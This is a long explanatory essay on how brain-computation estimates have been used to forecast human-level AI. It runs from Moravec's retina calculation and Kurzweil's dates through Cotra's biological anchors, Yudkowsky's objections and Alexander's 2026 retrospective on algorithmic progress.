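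Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that the computation needed to build a mind depends on how much the builders know, so counting what biology used is almost no help in estimating what engineers will need.

Nobody knows how much computation a more efficient search than evolution would save. Shulman and Bostrom say the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. AlphaStar doesn't show how large it would be, because it had one game to learn and its designers' own intelligence went into the program. Cotra also lists reasons why her total could be too low. For example, simulating early animals' DNA might take more computation than simulating their few neurons.

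Most of the computation in the sum may also have been irrelevant to human evolution. Our last common ancestor with nematodes lived more than 500 million years ago, and no nematode since then has passed on any genes to a person. Counting only our own ancestors would cut the total enormously, but probably by too much. Selection depends on how an animal fares against its rivals, so the rivals belong in the count, as do the other species that were their food, predators and parasites. Someone rerunning evolution also wouldn't know in advance which early worms would have descendants worth following.

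### Was Earth lucky?

The objection that Shulman and Bostrom examine most closely is that our own existence may be no evidence that evolution usually produces intelligence. Whether intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life or one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million of these planets, an engineer would need a million runs on average, and the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a correction of up to this size.

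Whether our existence counts as evidence depends on an unresolved question in probability, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people are created in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand are created in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone wakes up in one of the first ten rooms and wonders how the coin landed.

According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists. A low room number is certain after heads and has a 1 in 100 chance after tails, so someone who sees one should consider heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely before they see their room number. A low number exactly cancels that advantage, so heads and tails end up equally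 likely.

Under self-sampling, our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence is common or extremely rare, as long as we compare ourselves only with other evolved intelligent beings. Under self-indication, intelligence is almost certainly not extremely rare, because a universe where it evolves easily contains vastly more observers like us. That would answer the objection, but it draws a sweeping conclusion about biology from hardly any biological evidence. The same assumption also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided we gave that a nonzero probability to begin with.

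Better evidence comes from abilities that evolved more than once. Even if we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligent life evolved, that wouldn't explain why octopuses are clever too. Their last common ancestor with us was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, and they evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately from us. Crows and elephants are further examples. So these abilities are probably not hard to evolve from such a worm. This evidence doesn't show how hard it was to evolve what the worm already had, including neurons, or the human abilities that crows lack, which evolved only once.

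Suppose life had to pass several hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happened in time, they would be spaced fairly evenly, and the habitable time left after the last one would be about as long as the other gaps. Earth is about 5 billion years old and may have a billion habitable years left, which suggests about five such steps. Humans and chimpanzees separated only about 6 million years ago, so a hard step is unlikely to lie between them. The method can't distinguish a hard step from a nearly impossible one, though, so the origin of neurons might still have been extraordinary luck.

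The corrections for poor search and for luck shift the estimate in opposite directions, and we can't reliably estimate the size of either. The 10⁴¹ FLOP figure is therefore a weak reason to think that human-level AI is possible with a finite amount of compute, and a very poor estimate of how much it will take.

### Is pretraining more like evolution or childhood?

In his 2025 interview, Karpathy called pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, "crappy evolution". He meant that it is a practical way to give a model a lot built in before further learning begins. He doesn't think the result resembles an animal, because the model learns by imitating what people have put on the internet.

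Patel objected that everything evolution passes on has to fit in a small genome, so it can supply a way of learning but very little knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies a huge amount of knowledge. Karpathy largely agreed, but replied that pretraining gives a model both facts and general methods, including the ability to learn from examples in its instructions, known as in-context learning. He suspects that the facts get in the way and would like to remove many of them, leaving what he calls a "cognitive core". Such a model would resemble a newborn more closely than any current model does.

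Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a position in between in a February 2026 conversation with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He accepted that the difference in sample efficiency is real, but said that models start from random parameters, while a brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He therefore placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. Patel asked why developers still train models on so many specific tasks if models can learn new ones so well from context. Amodei answered that developers do this to produce general ability, which was also why they widened the range of training text.

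One can also argue that pretraining mostly corresponds to a single lifetime of growth and learning. The genome is too small to hold most of the information in an adult's synapses, so nearly all of it must come from growth and experience, just as nearly all the information in a model's parameters comes from pretraining. On this view, the genome corresponds to the short program that defines the model and its training method. The argument is strong for stored knowledge but weaker for the ability to learn, because many synapses may be redundant and a small inherited part of the information could still make the rest possible.

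The choice determines which quantities to compare. The table uses V4-Pro's training and, for in-context learning, a million-token prompt, the length Amodei mentioned.

| Assumption | Human side | Model side | Larger figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining is like a lifetime (words) | 180 million by age 18 | 25 trillion | model, 140,000 times |
| Pretraining is like a lifetime (computation) | about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32 | about 10²⁵ FLOP | model, 10 times |
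| Pretraining is like evolution (computation) | about 10⁴¹ FLOP | about 10²⁵ FLOP | evolution, 10¹⁶ times |
| In-context learning is like a lifetime (words) | 180 million by age 18 | 750,000 | person, 240 times |

The model is a very inefficient learner if pretraining is like a lifetime, but pretraining was extremely efficient if it is like evolution. In the second case, the fair test of the model's learning is how well it picks up something new from a single prompt. Amodei's middle position gives no ratio, because calculating one would require knowing what share of evolution's work pretraining has to repeat.

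The lifetime comparison seems better for facts and vocabulary, which no genome could contain. For the ability to learn, some allowance for evolution is reasonable, but adding the full 10⁴¹ FLOP to the human side alone would ignore that the model has also benefited from evolution. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that gradual improvements in our ancestors' brains didn't matter much until culture let people pass on what they had learned. A language model trains on the written part of that culture. The people who wrote it had evolved brains and had spent years learning, and the model's 10²⁵ FLOP includes none of that computation.

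## How have brain counts been turned into dates for human-level AI?

To turn a count of the brain into a date, a forecaster needs an amount of computation that AI would require and a trend in how much computation people can buy. The forecast is the year in which the second reaches the first. If people can afford an amount A now, the requirement is R, and A doubles every h years, then

wait in years = h × log₂(R / A)

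The date depends on the logarithm of R, so errors in R change it fairly little. With a doubling time of 18 months, a brain figure that is 1,000 times too low makes the forecast 15 years too early. The doubling time matters more, because the wait grows in proportion to it.

### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made several forecasts of human-level AI from the 1970s on. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that he began while trying to make a computer see depth, when his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for the task. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹² operations a second. AI researchers' computers then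 did about 10⁶. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale effort could close the gap in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers.

In the mid-1980s, Hans Moravec redid his earlier estimate of the brain's computing power more carefully for his book *Mind Children* (1988). He started from the retina because scientists knew what it does and computer vision programs did something similar. Matching its edge and motion detection took about 10⁹ operations a second. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10¹³ operations a second for the whole brain, and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach this by about 2020 or 2030.

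The formula gives nearly the same answer. A workstation costing tens of thousands of dollars did about 10⁶ operations a second in the mid-1980s, so computing had to become roughly 10 million times cheaper. Moravec had found that the cost of a transistor fell a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, a ten-million-fold fall takes 35 years, which gives a date of about 2020.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, sets out the retina calculation in full. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting on edges or motion in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

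10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images/s = 10⁹ instructions/s

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second. This is ten times his earlier figure because he now scaled up by volume instead of neuron count, reasoning that neurons elsewhere tend to be larger than those in the retina. He also set a harder target, a personal computer costing $1,000. His date was still about 2030, because computing costs had fallen faster in the 1990s than before.

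Starting from the retina has the advantage of comparing a piece of tissue with a program that does roughly the same job. The multiplication by 100,000 is the weak step, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computation per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programmers could reproduce that computation about as efficiently.

Moravec thought that computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive, and that the software would follow. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get faster machines. For example, robots had run at about 10⁶ instructions a second for decades, and they began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances when workstations reached 10⁸ in the 1990s.

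Moravec did not think that programmers could write down intelligence as a set of conscious rules. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Moravec and Hanson 1998), he said that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as fast hardware. He planned to develop robots in stages that paralleled the evolution of the brain. Hanson asked whose computers were supposed to set the pace of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. Few people would expect that to work, so hardware is presumably not the only thing holding researchers back.

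### Kurzweil's earlier date

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's estimate. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He still arrived at an earlier date, expecting a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020, because he thought the doubling time would keep getting shorter.

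In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil lowered the figure to 10¹⁶ and dated the software separately. He expected increasingly detailed brain scans to lead to working models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom combined the same elements and argued that superhuman AI would probably arrive in the first third of this century.

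### From running a brain to training one

All these forecasts estimated when a machine would be fast enough to run a mind. In her 2020 report, Cotra instead estimated when someone could afford to train one. She assumed that a transformative model would run at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a speed the supercomputer Fugaku already exceeded that year. But the lowest of her three estimates for training a brain-sized neural network was 10³¹ FLOP, which would have taken Fugaku nearly 800,000 years.

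Her simplest estimate, the lifetime anchor, assumes that engineers' learning methods are about as efficient as a child's. Her central figure for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about one FLOP for each spike arriving at each synapse. A person takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to reach peak productivity, so the total is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

She did not think this would be enough. AI models already needed far more experience than people. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had processed as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes of 32 years, and AlphaStar had played StarCraft for 10,000 such lifetimes. Babies may also inherit useful expectations that a model would have to learn. She therefore multiplied the total by 1,000, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", which gave a median of 10²⁷ FLOP.

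Cotra then adjusted her lifetime anchor estimate to reflect that no company had yet built transformative AI. AlphaStar's training took 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. If spending that much, or a few times more, could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, which moved the median to about 10²⁸. This argument depends on companies recognising the opportunity. Cotra accepted that markets aren't always efficient, but still gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 per cent.

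### Training a network the size of a brain

Cotra put most of her weight on three anchors that assume a neural network of roughly the brain's size. In these anchors, the model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her estimate for the brain. She added the factor of ten to allow for engineers' designs being less efficient than evolved ones, as human technologies often are.

The next step is to estimate the number of parameters. Typical networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input. People speak about 2.5 words a second, read about 4, and react in about a quarter of a second, so a model working at human speed might process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. That makes 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, which is close to the number of synapses in a brain.

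Larger networks need more data. From past training runs, Cotra estimated that the number of data points grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters, P. With the values she used in one example, it is

1,700 × P^0.8 = 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴

or about two data points per parameter.

The remaining input is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience in one data point. A language model that predicts the next token can find out almost at once whether it was right. A model that runs a company might have to wait years to learn whether a decision was good. The complete formula is

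training FLOP = model's FLOP/s × effective horizon length in seconds × number of data points

For an effective horizon length of 32 seconds, the middle of her short range, this gives

10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP

Her own median for this case was lower, about 10³¹. She gave each input a wide range of values and combined the ranges, and the median of the result can differ from the product of the central values.

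### How long before a model knows it did well?

The effective horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible, a range of about eight orders of magnitude. The training requirement rises in direct proportion to the horizon length.

Her argument for a long horizon starts with how people learn. She thought a single transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and that engineers were unlikely to write such a good learning method by hand. They would instead have to train a model until it developed its own. Evolution produced this ability in animals by selecting over generations that lasted months or years, so telling which of two similar models learns better might take that much experience.

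She used the same idea to explain why no AI system could yet learn a new video game as quickly as a person. The genome anchor implied that training such a system would have cost about $2.25 million, but an ordinary neural network would have needed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million. Nobody had much reason to spend that much on learning video games, so the lack of such a system was not strong evidence against this approach.

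Several things can also shorten the wait. A model can imitate experts, or people can reward steps they expect to work out well, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A long piece of reasoning may consist of short steps that a model can learn separately. Some long tasks also require little extra learning once a model has the short skills. A match in the video game Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program played well with an effective horizon length of about 2 minutes because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

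The average task length depends heavily on how the training data is divided among tasks. Suppose a fifth of the data goes to tasks lasting one second, a fifth of the remainder to tasks ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years, with whatever is left going to the longest tasks. The average is then about 4.4 years. If each share is four fifths instead, the average is 15 minutes.

Later experiments supported part of this method. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes tests in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions. The compute required still rose regularly with model size, but the multiplier in that relationship differed greatly between environments. These results make the form of her equation more credible, but they don't show which multiplier applies to transformative AI.

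The table shows all six anchors, including the genome and evolution anchors, which also use her estimates of brain computation. Each weight is the probability she gave that the anchor describes the minimum requirement with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Basis of the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's brain activity up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
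| Neural network, short | Effective horizon length of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium | Effective horizon length of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long | Effective horizon length of about 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

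The weights add up to 90 per cent. The other 10 per cent covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, in which case she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

### From FLOP to a year

Three trends determine when a project can afford a training run: the price of computing, the amount someone will spend, and how fast better methods reduce the compute required. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's other inputs with those of a forecasting tournament. It reports that Cotra expected the price to halve every 2.5 years and the compute requirement to halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Cotra also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double about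 every 2.5 years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest national economy's GDP.

The medium neural-network anchor has the largest weight, so it makes a good example. For simplicity, suppose all three trends have a doubling or halving time of 2.5 years. By 2025, prices have halved twice, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Better methods have also halved the requirement twice, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 7.5 × 10³³ FLOP.

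| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | $16 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1 × 10²⁹ | 4.7 × 10³² |
| 2045 | $256 billion | 1 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10³¹ | 2.9 × 10³¹ |

The lines cross in about 2045. If spending doubles every 8.4 years and nothing else changes, they cross in about 2051. If we instead keep the original trends and use the short neural-network anchor, which lowers the requirement by a factor of 3,000, they cross in 2035 or 2036, only about ten years earlier than in the original case.

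Very different anchors can give similar dates because the gap between supply and requirement narrows quickly. In the example it narrows eightfold every 2.5 years, so even a thousandfold error moves the date by only about eight years. Alexander found it suspicious that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, although the estimates of required compute covered 17 orders of magnitude. Fast trends account for much of that agreement, so it isn't strong evidence that the anchors are right. Cotra's model also let all three trends level off eventually, which delays the dates for the largest requirements much more than the example would.

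The weighted anchors gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Strictly, these are the chances that some project could afford the necessary computation. Cotra expected them to be too high for the next few years, when developers might still lack suitable data or testing, and too low for the distant future, when someone might have found a quite different route.

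Alexander altered the weights, cut the spending limit to 0.1 per cent of GDP, and assumed slower economic growth, slower price falls and faster progress in methods. Together, these changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065. Hadshar found a much larger shift using the tournament's median forecasts, made in 2022 by people with strong forecasting records. The forecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, spending to double every 8.4 years, and prices to halve every 4.1 years. With Cotra's training requirements unchanged, these inputs gave a median of about 2090, and the slower growth in spending made the most difference.

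### How firm were the numbers?

Cotra described the 2020 report as work in progress and asked readers not to circulate it widely in simplified form. She said the weights were debatable and depended on personal judgment. For example, she gave an 80 per cent chance that the computation in the long neural-network anchor, or less, would be enough with 2020 methods, but could see how someone else might say one third.

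She was also unsure about the trends. Hadshar quotes her calling the hardware forecasts "unusually unstable" and saying that a conversation with an expert could easily change her mind. She trusted them most up to about 2040. She had spent less time on progress in methods than on any of the model's other three main parts, and had used her judgment to adjust other researchers' figures.

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) says that the model's median of about 2050 had been close to her overall view in 2020, but that she had since moved her own median to 2040. Four years later, the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* called a date in the 2050s no longer plausible.

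It is less clear whether she meant the date as a limit or a best guess. The model gives something like a latest date if a large training run would work and developers can also take any cheaper route they find. But missing data or other obstacles could make the true date later. She weighed these considerations and treated the output as a rough central estimate.

### When AI speeds up AI research

In Cotra's model, progress in hardware and methods doesn't depend on how capable AI has become. Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, lets AI speed up that progress, because systems that can't yet do everything people do may still automate part of the research on chips and training methods. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes the resulting loop, in which early systems speed up research a little, later ones do so more, and each advance comes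 sooner than it otherwise would.

Davidson's "effective FLOP gap" measures how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can readily perform 20 per cent of them, weighted by their economic value in 2022. His best guess was a factor of 10,000.

With the trends in the worked example, growing by 10,000 times takes about 11 years. If AI doubled the pace of improvement in both hardware and methods throughout, while spending grew as before, it would take less than 7 years. In Davidson's model, the speed-up increases gradually as AI automates more tasks. The speed-up shortens the forecast without changing the estimate of what the brain does, but it depends on how much research AI can take over and how quickly that research leads to better chips and methods.

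### A requirement without a brain

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of the research organisation Epoch AI proposed a way to estimate the requirement without any biology, which they called the direct approach. It uses a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, to estimate how much of the model's writing an ideal judge would have to read to tell it from a person's.

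Let d be the part of the loss that a perfect predictor could avoid. Each token then gives the judge, on average, an amount of evidence equal to d. To reach odds of 10 to 1 that a model wrote the text, the judge needs about

ln(10) / d = 2.3 / d tokens

A model can pass as a person for 23 tokens when d is 0.1 and for 230 tokens when d is 0.01. Halving d doubles this length. If a model could pass as a person for the length of a scientific paper, it could presumably do the intellectual work of writing one.

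The result is meant as an upper bound, because a model can do useful research without writing like a person. The bound may be very loose. For models trained like Chinchilla, halving d takes about 90 times the compute, so passing as human for 100 times as long takes about 10¹³ times the compute. The bound also depends on loss continuing to fall in the same way far beyond any model trained so far.

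### Cannell's comparison with animals

Jacob Cannell returned to biological comparisons in *AI Timelines via Cumulative Optimization Power* (2022), but used them to compare existing systems. He multiplied the rate of computation of an animal's brain by the time it had spent learning, and used training compute as the equivalent for an AI model. He argued that these totals roughly matched the relative abilities of animals and AI models, and that the largest training runs were approaching the human total. He put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032 at about 75 per cent.

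Cotra estimated that a mouse's brain performs about 10¹² FLOP/s, which comes to about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP over a two-year life. Training AlphaStar took over 1,000 times as much computation, or about a tenth of what a person's brain does in 32 years. But when running, AlphaStar performs only about as much computation per second as a honeybee's brain, according to Alexander's account of Cotra's report.

AlphaStar plays StarCraft better than nearly anyone, but it can't find food or avoid a cat as a mouse can, so neither comparison measures its general ability. Cannell's total also leaves out the evolutionary prior, so a newborn mouse counts as having had no training. Forecasting from the total requires assuming that the same relation between compute and ability holds for brains and AI models, but it often fails even between AI models trained by different methods.

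## How have those dates held up, and what does the record say about the method?

A forecast based on the brain can be wrong about how much computation AI requires, how much people will be able to afford, or whether AI will follow once they can afford enough. Two errors can also cancel, so whether a date turns out to be right is weak evidence about the method. The oldest forecasts are the easiest to check because the dates they gave for hardware have passed.

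### Moravec and Kurzweil

In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10¹³ operations a second, his estimate for the brain, before 2010, and a personal computer to do so by 2030. Paul Christiano quotes the passage in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. In the main text, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, says the supercomputer arrived in 2008. He gives no source, and the true date was probably earlier. In 2003, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple computers into a machine that exceeded 10¹³ floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s) and cost about $5 million. The personal computer came early too. In 2020, a chip that did 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost about $10,000, or $1,000 per 10¹³ FLOP/s.

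It is less clear when Moravec expected human-level AI. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Moravec promises strong AI for about 2010. Christiano finds this uncharitable and reads the book as pointing to a date between 2010 and 2030. Another commenter cites a passage that puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. That date has not yet passed, but hardware that met Moravec's estimate has existed for about two decades without human-level AI.

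The forecasts wrongly assumed that suitable software would soon follow once computers were fast enough. Their guess about speed may have been reasonable, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro does about 10¹³ FLOP/s in one conversation. But nobody could have produced such a model in 2010. Researchers had not yet invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and training the model would have taken too long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which would take about 63,000 years on a machine that does 10¹³ FLOP/s.

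Moravec was right about the hardware but not about conversation, and Kurzweil's record is the reverse. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2020, some 2,000 times what it did buy. He also expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, and if Mordecki is right that hardly anyone now disputes that one has, it happened early. Computing power and conversational ability therefore seem to be less closely linked than Moravec thought.

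### Past one lifetime of computation

Cotra's lifetime anchor started at 10²⁴ FLOP and had a median of 10²⁸ FLOP after her adjustments. The table compares both figures with Epoch AI's estimates for three models.

| Model | Training compute | Compared with 10²⁴ FLOP | Compared with 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 times as much | 1/500 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 times as much | 1/200 |
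| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 times as much | 1/20 |

The leading closed models of 2026 are missing because they have no training compute estimates. Uncertainty about the brain doesn't change the result for Grok 4. Even at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, 32 years of brain activity comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's training compute.

GPT-4 could not do everything a 32-year-old can, so a lifetime's worth of computation, 10²⁴ FLOP, is not enough with the methods used to train it. A better method might need only that much, as a child does with some help from evolution. Grok 4's training used 500 times that amount, but this does not put it above human level.

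The raised figure is harder to test because it is based on 2020 methods. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, Grok 4's compute was equivalent to 3⁵ = 243 times as much in 2020, or about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 12 times the lifetime anchor. If efficiency rose only fourfold over the five years, which is close to what Cotra expected, it was equivalent to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a fifth of the anchor. On the faster estimate, compute has passed the anchor and transformative AI has not yet arrived, so the anchor, to which Cotra had given little weight, was too low.

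### Can a brain count fix the requirement at all?

Yudkowsky's objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is to the whole approach. AI becomes possible when the available computation, A, reaches the requirement, R. But R depends on K, how much people know about building minds. The condition is

A(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where t is the year. A forecaster can plot A from past prices. K also rises over time, but nobody has a good way to measure it. The function R, which gives the computation needed at each level of knowledge, is almost completely unknown. A brain count gives the computation used by a design that evolution found, by methods unlike any that engineers use. It therefore doesn't give R for any level of human knowledge, and without R there is no date, however accurate the count and the price trend are.

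He compares this with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. We can see this is absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks comparing their computation would look just as absurd if we knew how each one uses computation.

Yudkowsky's one conclusion about the date is that an estimate based on today's methods will probably be too high, because R falls as knowledge accumulates. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that better methods would steadily reduce the requirement. Yudkowsky replied that, at her rate, methods would have become only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone with 2006 methods and 50 times the computation should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021, which he found unbelievable.

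A tripling every year would give a factor of 14 million over those 15 years, which is easier to believe. But any single factor can mislead, because the gain from better software depends on the level of performance being compared. Christiano gives an example from chess in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, but no practical amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to the level of 2015.

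Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk at the time, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report. In his reading, Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a very large network by a known method, without assuming that AI would copy biology or even come from current methods. If that training would work, someone will probably have built transformative AI by that date, either in that way or a cheaper one. The calculation therefore gives a soft upper limit on the arrival date, and unexpected discoveries would only bring that date forward.

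This answers the claim that a brain count determines nothing only if the known method would work at that size. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. He suspected that a brain-sized GPT-3, trained the same way, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to GPT-3's design would probably work, given enough computation and decades to refine it.

Events since 2021 favour Karnofsky on this point, because developers have gone well beyond GPT-3 with larger networks of the same general kind. But they have changed the methods a good deal, so nobody has tested the original design at that scale. Yudkowsky named mixture-of-experts, in which a model uses only some of its parts at a time, as an example of a technique that might cut costs, though he doubted it would lead anywhere. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both use it.

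However, if 2052 is an upper limit, roughly the latest likely date, the median should be earlier, unless other obstacles cause about as much delay, as Cotra judged. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against that judgment than against the limit, because the brain count gives no evidence on whether the corrections toward an earlier and a later date are equal.

He also argued that forecasters have tended to put strong AI 30 years away whenever they were asked, an observation he credits to Charles Platt. A 2020 forecast of about 2050 fits that pattern. Karnofsky answered that past forecasts follow it only loosely and that his own median was 40 years away. He also thought "a few decades" had been a good answer for some time. If transformative AI came around 2060, as he then expected, someone who in 1988 had predicted it for 2010 to 2020 would have done much better than the many people who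 dismissed the idea.

### Which trend was wrong?

In February 2026, Alexander revisited Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He argues that the framework was sound but that one input made the date wrong. Cotra expected methods to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but they improved by about 200 per cent, or threefold.

Her forecast of physical computing has held up very well. Under the trends in the earlier worked example, the largest training budget of 2025 would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. The tournament forecasters whose inputs Hadshar used did much worse on spending. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train.

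In the same example, better methods cut the requirement fourfold by 2025. A threefold gain every year would have cut it 243-fold, about 60 times as much. Cotra's main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown (2020) of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The best of them needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, which implies that the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could work directly towards a high score on an image test but had no such test for a transformative model.

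Even without Cotra's adjustment, that study implies a gain of only about 1.7 times a year. Alexander argues that the figure is low because AlexNet's task had become easy, and methods improve much faster on tasks that are still hard. The threefold estimate comes largely from language models built from 2012 onwards, so Cotra seems to have misjudged how fast methods were already improving, rather than missed a later speed-up. But the threefold estimate is also uncertain, since estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary widely.

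Alexander's figures for the size of the error need some correction. He writes that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. He also uses 3.6 for the actual growth in physical compute, which he multiplies by the threefold gain in methods to get 10.7. His figures come from John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025, but Crox gives about 12-fold for the recent trend and about 2.5-fold for Davidson's original settings. The expected rate also depends on which years are averaged, because Cotra assumed that spending would jump to $1 billion by 2025 and then grow slowly. In the worked example, effective compute grows only 2.3-fold a year after 2025.

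Alexander adds that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with the new trends. But with the trends alone, Crox's date moved only from the original 2040 to late 2034. He reached about 2030 by also lowering the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000. To get the lower figure, he guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's estimate of the gap between partial and full automation to work out how much more effective compute full automation would take. About half of the change in Crox's date therefore came from replacing the original requirement with a judgment about what existing systems could do.

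However, correcting the trends changes Cotra's dates greatly. The table extends the worked example to all six anchors. The revised dates start from Grok 4 in 2025 and assume that methods improved threefold a year from 2020 and that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year after 2025.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Date with original trends | Date with revised trends |
|---|---|---|---|
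| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2027 | 2024 |
| Neural network, short | 10³¹ | 2035 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2042 | 2029 |
| Neural network, medium | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2045 | 2030 |
| Neural network, long | 10³⁸ | 2055 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2063 | 2037 |

The later revised dates are probably too early, because spending can't keep growing this fast. Crox thought the recent pace could last only until about 2030, after which a developer would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the next generation of data centres, so he built a slowdown into his forecast from 2025 onwards. Even so, the table supports Alexander's main point. Someone who chose the medium anchor in 2020 and got the trends right would have forecast roughly 2030.

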